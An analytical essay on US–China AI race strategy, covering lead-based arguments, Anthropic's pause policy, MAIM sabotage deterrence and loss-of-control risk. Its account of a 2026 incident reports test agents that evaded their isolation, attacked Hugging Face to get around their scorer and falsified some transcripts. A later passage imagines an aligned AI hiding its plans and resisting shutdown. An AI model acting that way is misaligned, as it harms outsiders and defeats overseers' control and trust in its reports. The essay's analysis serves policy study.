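In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record of repression makes it reckless to assume the best. He judged the best Chinese models at the time to be no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up by building more power plants and data centers and by stealing American algorithms.

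He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what falling behind could mean. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, because the gains from cheating would be too large. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheat who built a hundred more would have gained little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the same hundred would give the cheat complete superiority. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble the second case, since a secret project that got a few months ahead might gain complete superiority too.

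Instead he wants the United States to build a lead and "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point or using much of its computing power to study alignment. It could do this and stay ahead if it had a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses a similar argument to call for a slowdown. He says two developments persuaded him, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and then democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the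 risk.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei would let democracies slow AI development only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that with a longer slowdown, those projects could pull ahead, take risks that American companies avoid, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and calls for tighter controls on advanced chips and on unauthorized distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs without permission).

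These controls matter to Amodei's plan because the current lead is short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months. A six-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up nearly all of that, and Amodei wants a year or two. The same article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not distill American companies' models, copy their proven methods, or steal their secrets. If the United States could stop all of this, the lead would be just long enough for the low end of Amodei's range. But controls can't stop researchers from reading one another's papers, so the real gain would be smaller.

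Each month of delay may also shrink the lead by less than a month. Suppose American companies finish their models on time but hold them back for six months of safety testing. Chinese companies then have to wait up to six months longer to learn from them, so the real gap may barely change. Cutting computing power would shrink the lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States about 16 times China's computing power, or four doublings. If each doubling adds about the same amount of capability, the United States would lose only a quarter of the lead its computing power provides by giving up half of that power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, similarly concludes that safety measures are too small a burden to decide the race.

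These estimates suggest that the United States can do safety work now and still keep its lead, so fear of China is a poor excuse for skipping it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same gap. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts".

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop, but he asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. A few months' lead on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) matters militarily only if it gives one side a weapon or defense that the other cannot counter in time. Aschenbrenner's answer is that superintelligence would quickly supply the weapons and factories too. Without that assumption, a short lead is much less valuable and would provide much less safety.

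### Why a cautious company stays at the frontier

Companies that worry about safety make a similar argument for building the systems they worry about. They argue that if they stopped, others would carry on and the most careful people would lose their influence. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

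Anthropic also hopes to change its competitors' behavior through what it calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example from Amodei, who asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

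Access to the most capable models is another reason to stay ahead of rivals. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would, in his view, have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, some safety research is possible only with systems close to the dangerous ones, although a company doesn't have to be the first to build them.

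Anthropic's changes to its promise to pause show where this reasoning can lead. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of the policy with published plans for safety work and reports on risk. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

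A company that expects its rivals to continue regardless has an obvious reason to pause only if it has a significant lead. Otherwise, a pause would slow it down without preventing anyone else from building the dangerous system. But if every leading developer adopted this rule, none would pause while they were level, even if each would gladly have done so together with the rest. The rule would thus prevent pauses in a close race, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the pressure to cut safety work to be greatest. A single company's rule cannot solve this problem, but an agreement among companies, as in the second step of Amodei's plan, could.

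The change also supports the claim that good intentions may not last. A competitor that slowed down in 2024 because it trusted Anthropic's promise would have found the promise gone two years later, even if no one at Anthropic had become reckless. According to thezvi, Amodei promises in his follow-up essay to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but does not explain why he expects to notice that this has happened and then stop.

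Thezvi also thinks that Anthropic could influence safety practices from second place. In his view, Anthropic's push toward superintelligence encourages others to hurry as well as to be careful, and the safety gains are not worth the added haste. This objection is strongest if Anthropic's models speed up the whole field. If other companies would have reached the same point at the same time, the world gets Anthropic's caution without a faster race, but nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

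### What a lead looks like to the rival

Katzke and Futerman make the main reply to the case for a lead. They argue that Amodei's 2024 plan for military superiority gives China reason to fear for its security, even if the plan's purpose is defensive. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, China should not rely on American good intent either. If both countries insist on being ahead, at least one must fail, and each step it takes to catch up will leave the other less time for safety. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

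There is some evidence of this distrust among people who build Chinese models. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within about a year. He reasons that other companies would end his career even if he stopped working, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Anthropic gives nearly the same argument for staying at the frontier. However, Liu speaks only for himself, and he is describing a race among companies rather than armies.

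People who favor an American lead argue that China will compete anyway. Situational Awareness argues that Americans should plan for an all-out Chinese effort once Beijing understands what is at stake. If that is correct, American restraint would not prevent a race, and the only question is who starts ahead. But Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy in late 2025 as following closely and putting AI to practical use, and notes that leaders who expected superintelligence would worry much more about being a year or two behind. A campaign for a decisive American lead might help convince China's leaders that superintelligence is coming.

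Another answer is that chip controls work regardless of China's intentions. They may make China more eager to compete, but they leave it with fewer resources to do so. This seems partly right. Chinese companies remain short of computing power, although NDTV reports that they have continued to narrow the gap despite the restrictions. The controls also make it harder to ask for China's help. Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering, and in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the analyst Lizzi Lee wonders what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

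The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses a game model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to criticize Amodei's plan. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leading country pauses and the country behind uses the pause to speed up. Amodei wants to prevent this with export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the country behind comes to expect greater harm to itself from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not raise that expectation. The article therefore faults Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing.

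Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return. He thinks China would agree because it would know that it could not win.

But China would then have to trust an American promise just as the United States was about to gain the power to break it. Aschenbrenner's own argument assumes that nobody should stake their survival on a rival's intentions. He also concedes, like Katzke and Futerman, that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centers. China would find an earlier offer easier to believe, because the United States would still have something to fear from breaking it, but China would also have less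 reason to give up the race.

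## The view that rivals should restrain each other by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, as a way for rival states to restrain each other without relying on promises. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and each state holds back because it expects to be sabotaged. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack.

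### Making a sprint futile

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whatever it intends, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. On this view, rivals have reason to disable the state's AI project without first working out its motives.

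*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threats of sabotage mainly to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit ten years of progress into one, so a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one.

The paper describes a ladder of attacks. At the bottom, spies read a developer's internal messages and get into its employees' devices. One step up, hackers or insiders steal a model or quietly spoil its training, for example by making chips fail more often. The third step is open cyberattacks, such as deleting code or shutting down a data center's power supply. The fourth is physical strikes on data centers and power plants, and the last is broader hostilities, in which states attack many data centers at once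 or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need missiles, because cyberattacks can do severe damage and training is unpredictable enough to hide many of them.

A state would struggle to protect its AI project from sabotage. It cannot yet defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

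The threat changes the payoffs of the race. Let $s$ be the chance that a rival wrecks a sprint, and $M$ the value of a wrecked sprint to the state that attempted it. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint when

$$s > \frac{DC - CC}{DC - M}$$

Suppose a rival values racing ahead alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and a sabotaged attempt to race ahead at 1. A chance of sabotage just above one in three is then enough to deter even an expansionist. If the expansionist values dominance at 10 instead of 4, the chance must exceed about 78%. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore makes a rival's intentions matter less, but deterring a rival that values dominance more still requires a higher chance of sabotage.

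The ability to sabotage also reduces how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. In the earlier stag hunt with outcomes worth 4, 3, 2 and −7, a state had to be 90% sure that its rival would hold back too. If the state has an 80% chance of stopping a rival's sprint and restoring mutual restraint, it needs to be only 17% sure. But if stopping the sprint causes a conflict that leaves the state with 2 instead of 4, the figure rises to 64%. MAIM could therefore ease a security dilemma if sabotage were reliable and did not lead to something worse.

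### Maintaining the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to be the default, but that rivals must act to keep the standoff stable. They recommend that rivals make their escalation ladders clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend improving cyberweapons so that rivals don't need missiles, building data centers far from cities, and keeping AI chips away from extremists and rogue states, which may not respond rationally to threats.

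On this view, rivals should also let each other inspect their data centers, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. In time, AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it complies, which would protect its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to bring about this cooperation, because states won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification or the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think an American project to win the race outright would invite an attack.

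Maintaining this deterrent requires states to leave their most valuable data centers exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI rivals to agree not to fortify data centers, and they cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses to preserve their mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project after refusing to negotiate and ignoring milder attacks, it will have confirmed its belligerent intentions.

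But a state that has just suffered an attack has a defensive reason to strengthen its security. Treating its fear as proof of guilt repeats Acheson's mistake about NATO. Ordinary security measures raise the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models from terrorists, but the same protection keeps out a rival government's spies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists policies that would suit supporters of MAIM, including not pursuing the top level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and hack it if necessary. Under MAIM, then, a developer that guards carefully against theft may look as if it is preparing to race ahead.

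In Jervis's terms, MAIM deliberately leaves the advantage with offense, which is doubly dangerous unless outsiders can tell a sprint from careful work.

### What rivals can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the United States and China cannot see each other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. It was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. In its main example, American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and begin sabotage. But the chips were for a national cloud computing service, and China may retaliate. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and the United States does nothing while China gains a decisive lead.

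Spies can most easily count things like chips and data centers, which are poor measures of AI progress. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data also matter and are harder to see from outside, as DeepSeek's unexpected success in January 2025 showed.

If sprints are rare, even a good indicator will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a sprint in any year. The watching state's indicators catch 90% of sprints but also raise an alarm in 10% of years without one. An alarm therefore means a 32% chance of a real sprint. If missing a sprint is ten times as bad as attacking an innocent project, the state should attack whenever the chance is above 9%, so it would attack after an alarm even though it knew the alarm was probably false. A rival that never sprinted would have about a 65% chance of being attacked within ten years.

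The escalation ladder helps somewhat, because a state can respond to a doubtful alarm by demanding an inspection or carrying out mild sabotage. But the milder the consequences of a mistaken response, the more readily the state will act on weak evidence.

AI Frontiers also warns that a breakthrough might happen before a rival understood the warning signs, so a frightened government may not dare to wait for better intelligence. Each side might then expect the other to attack once it believes superintelligence is close, and decide to attack first. The case for striking first is weaker for data centers than for missiles, because destroying a rival's data centers leaves it with most of its missiles and many of its hackers, which it can still use to wreck the attacker's project. Striking first would become more attractive if states came to depend on those data centers for their cyberattacks and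 defenses. On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

Monitoring would also have to cover many labs. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models and several more in allied countries, some with multiple sites. AI inspectors might help, but they do not exist yet.

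Spying can raise tensions, since the information that shows a government how far its rival has got may also help it catch up. Attackers use espionage to find their targets, so a company that discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to watch, to steal or to prepare an attack. Each state also has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so its rival will doubt even honest reassurance.

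Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they say these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. They expect MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation ladder to reduce them. This is a good answer if governments would resort to sabotage anyway, but otherwise a public doctrine of sabotage could prompt them to consider it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that so far neither side seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual.

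### Whether the threat would deter

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary published in the same month as the proposal. As Mazarr later summarized their case, the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. A state could also block the attack if it reached superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on cyberattacks, which avoid the first problem if a few well-chosen intrusions can stop a project, but a state with superintelligence could still block them.

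Rehman and colleagues also object that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. In the formula above, this makes $M$ equal to $CC$, so the chance of sabotage would have to be above 100% and no threat could deter. The objection overstates the loss if restraint means only giving up a sprint, since a restrained state would keep its ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have to divert money from research to protect itself. Threats aimed at recursion might also push it toward less dangerous methods.

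Several critics think MAIM lacks a clear trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes deterrence as a credible threat tied to a clearly communicated red line, and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

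Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a red line, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But a country that shuts down a power grid knows it has attacked someone, whereas AI research may become autonomous gradually, so a security seeker could cross its rival's line without realizing it. An expansionist could also exploit the vagueness by expanding in steps too small to justify an attack.

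Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited attacks could warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognizes them as attacks. Sabotage that is mistaken for a hardware fault may slow a project, but it does not warn the rival. A government that expects sabotage may also blame its rival for a real fault.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. But a security seeker would also describe its own project as self-defense, and would take an attack on it as proof that its fear was justified. Rehman and colleagues expect the result to be near-paranoid scrutiny and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

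### Whether states would play their parts

Delaney separates the question of whether sabotage will restrain the race from whether governments should want it to. He considers a case where the United States leads and China decides whether to attack. He gives rough probabilities for three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. | 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it, and many influential people there doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. |
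| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. | 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up quickly without attacking. |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. | 60% | The United States may think China is bluffing, or carry on in hardened or scattered data centers. |

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the path most likely to end in war. The numbers are personal judgments, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each of the three steps it requires is fairly plausible.

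Delaney treats the United States as a single actor while noting that private companies make many of its key decisions about AI. A threat against the US government restrains those companies only if the government can restrain them. MAIM also can't help two companies in the same country restrain each other, because sabotaging a competitor is a crime.

Delaney argues that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely alignment is to succeed without a slowdown, and how one values a future shared with China. In Delaney's view, people who prefer MAIM to an American race should leave data centers exposed and make China more worried about superintelligence, while those who prefer the race should harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment in either case.

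### Sabotage as a habit

MAIM's supporters hope that states will seldom have to carry out their threats, but the game models that Root published in June 2026 suggest that sabotage could become routine. Root starts with the one-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which both countries choose sabotage, and adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, however, repeated rounds could support restraint, so repetition doesn't have the same effect in every race.

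MAIM's threat of sabotage can deter a sprint only if a state that doesn't sprint is safe from attack. In Root's simplest game, neither state is safe, because each gains by slowing its rival whatever the rival is doing. Holding back brings no protection, so both may as well hurry. Root assumes two unified players with payoffs that favor sabotage, so the models don't show that real governments face this situation. They might not if both feared the same disasters. When Root includes misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI, cooperation to limit that spread becomes possible.

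### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each make its own program harder to attack. Under what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, each government would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse, hide and harden its data centers, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

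Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first futile, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on strikes that work. The nuclear case therefore supports the opposite of MAIM's advice on hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and want MAIM to hold for some years until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

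Resilience would shift the advantage toward defense, so each side could wait and see, as in the milder of Jervis's four worlds. But hardened data centers would also protect an expansionist state racing to superintelligence. Mazarr can accept this risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment that offers complete dominance. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about recursive self-improvement, a state that waits may lose its last chance to intervene. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed in a decisive moment might act rashly even if it never came.

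An accident could still happen even if the transition is gradual. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but American work on these problems cannot make a Chinese system safe, and keeping pace with a rival does not stop that rival from losing control of its AI.

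## The view that a well-meaning rival can be as dangerous as a hostile one

In the rivalries Jervis describes, the danger comes from what a rival wants or may come to want. A government that knew the intentions of a rival's admirals would know whether to fear their fleet, because the fleet follows their orders. An AI developer, however, may sincerely want a safe system and still build one that it cannot control. Outsiders therefore need to know both what a developer intends and whether its system will behave as intended.

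### Intent and control

Intent and control can combine in four ways.

| | The developer controls its system | The developer does not control its system |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intent** | Rivals are safe from the system. If they read the developer correctly, they can relax. | Rivals are in danger even if they read the developer correctly. |
| **Bad intent** | The developer can use the system to dominate its rivals. A correct reading warns them but does not make them safe. | The developer wants dominance, but its system endangers everyone, including the developer. A correct reading misses part of the danger. |

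Correctly recognizing that a rival developer means well brings safety only if that developer can also control its AI system. If it can't, the usual remedies of reassurance and threats are not enough. Both influence what a developer wants to do, so they may persuade it to slow down, but they can't give it control over a system it has already built.

A rival's intent matters less the more likely the rival is to lose control of its AI. Suppose an outsider sees a 30% chance that a rival is hostile and, independently, a 20% chance that it will lose control, and thinks either would be a disaster. The total risk of disaster is 44%, and proof of the rival's good intent would cut it to 20%. If the chance of losing control were only 2%, the same proof would cut the risk from 31% to 2%. If it were 90%, the risk would fall only from 93% to 90%. Two people who agree about a rival's intent can therefore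 disagree about how dangerous it is if they differ on how likely it is to lose control.

Good intent and control don't remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks, and making AI systems obey their developers eliminates only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. Misuse and preventive war, which Katzke and Futerman also describe, would remain. The other two risks don't require anyone to be hostile. Rapid changes could accumulate until societies collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because those who didn't would fall behind.

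### Why sincerity may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most uncompromising case for this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves. Many different goals could produce the same good behavior, and the differences may show only when the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Natural selection, for example, favored a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, but people now sweeten their drinks with substances that contain almost none.

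Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can't learn to control superintelligence by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious error. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can rarely repair once it is in flight. Some probes fail even though everyone involved wants them to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

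Many experts are much less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But a sincere developer can be frightening even if disaster is unlikely, just as a well-meaning pilot would persuade few people to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

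Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show how a race makes it harder for a sincere developer to stay in control. A developer's safety range is the most capable system it could handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built or deployed. The developer is safe while its safety range stays ahead of its frontier. If tests show that the frontier is about to overtake the safety range, the developer has to stop. Running the tests does little good if the developer is too afraid of its rivals to stop.

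If a race doubles the speed of development, developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, so they have half as long to use it for safety work. They reach every level of capability knowing less about how to control their systems. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that governments remove safety rules for fear of falling behind, and so lose tools for keeping advanced AI under human control.

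Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept the view, which Amodei shares, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and note that such systems could also help with the research. But they argue that nobody knows how much work alignment will take. Legislation, treaties and public debate also take time, however capable the AI becomes.

Even if every developer is careful, any one of them can make the fatal mistake. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party determines the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead with it is 41%.

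### An attack that no developer intended

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had been taking part in an internal test of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system carried out an attack on the company from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and taking credentials. The system seemed to be built on a security research tool, so the attacker could have been a laboratory or a criminal who had borrowed the tool.

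Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It said the model could have been either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely available one without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that someone wanted the attack to happen. Hugging Face did not mention a third, that a developer had lost control of its own unreleased model during a test. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but, as of July 20, had not publicly blamed anyone, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

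Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He had reasons to believe OpenAI, which had come forward to admit its role and was helping with the investigation. A rival government might have been harder to convince, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also blame a test that had gone wrong.

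OpenAI's agents had a motive that nobody at OpenAI had given them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted the solution to their test. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a somewhat different account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

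Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, and they wanted to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place.

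The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. They seem to have had nothing against Hugging Face, but it had something they wanted. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to an anthill that the builders of a hydroelectric project flood without hating ants.

METR's account of the motive is uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts. They found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. A developer accused of ordering an attack would want to show its accuser such transcripts, but they are less convincing if the agents can alter them.

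The incident shows that a developer can harm outsiders without meaning to, but it doesn't show that developers will lose control of superintelligence. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Stronger precautions might have stopped them, and OpenAI paused some training while it tightened its controls. If precautions work, outsiders can at least ask a sincere developer to take more. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that no precautions available today would contain a superintelligence.

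### Restraining everyone or stopping the others

If any developer might lose control of its AI, each has a reason to accept a halt that binds everyone. But each also has a reason to stop the others, either by building the technology first or by force. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the race. If a country refuses to join and builds a dangerous data center, even with good intentions, they want the other countries to explain their fear and, if that fails, to destroy the data center. Aschenbrenner instead treats the danger as a reason for the United States to win the race and spend part of its lead on safety.

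Trying to win makes sense only if a developer is safer than its rival by enough to outweigh the risk from added haste. Suppose a rival working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful developer enters the race, and the pressure raises the rival's chance to 30%. The careful developer's chance is 15%, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is then 22.5%, so joining has made the world less safe. If the careful developer's chance were 5%, the overall risk would be 17.5% and joining would help. Two well-meaning developers may each believe their own chance is 5%, and they will then race each other for the sake of safety. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no developer is that safe, so nobody should race, but the case for stopping others remains.

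The choice also depends on how much worse extinction would be than a rival's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They then raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits. This produces a trust dilemma, in which a country should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will. Without those further benefits, it would have to be certain that its rival would hold back.

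The authors intend only the order of these numbers to matter, but they may understate the case for restraint. They don't lower the value of racing alone to account for loss of control, although a lone racer can lose control too. They also set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance. If the danger makes a mutual race worse than holding back alone, a country should hold back even if it is certain its rival will race. But some officials may rank those outcomes the other way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that the attitude behind the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

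The case for force is strongest when a rival cannot be persuaded to stop, its system is very likely to escape control, and an attack would work without starting a larger war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that states could reliably tell when these conditions hold. A state might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there. Attacks might also only delay a rival, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum firmly recommend cooperation but are unsure about deterrence, because they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

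A rival's intent still matters, even if good intent doesn't make its system safe. A well-meaning developer that sees good evidence of danger has its own reasons to stop, and may welcome help. An expansionist developer also wants to keep control of its system, but it is more likely to suspect that a warning is a trick to slow it down.

### The aligned defender's problem

Suppose a developer with a powerful, aligned AI concludes that another developer's system is misaligned and growing stronger. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, so the developer may feel it has to act at once. Its AI might reach the same conclusion and act without waiting for permission.

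To disable the other system, the defender might have to break into other people's computers, gather more computing power, hide its plans and prevent anyone from shutting it down before it finished. A misaligned AI would have reason to do all of these things, because power and survival help with almost any goal. If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to act this way, the behavior gives outsiders no evidence of which kind they are watching.

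Outsiders would have good reason to fear an AI developer even if it honestly intended only defense. An AI that can disable any rival system gives its developer much of the power that an expansionist wants. If an American AI shut down a Chinese system that was about to escape control, China's leaders would see that the United States could do the same to any Chinese system. They would have to trust the United States to use this power only for defense.

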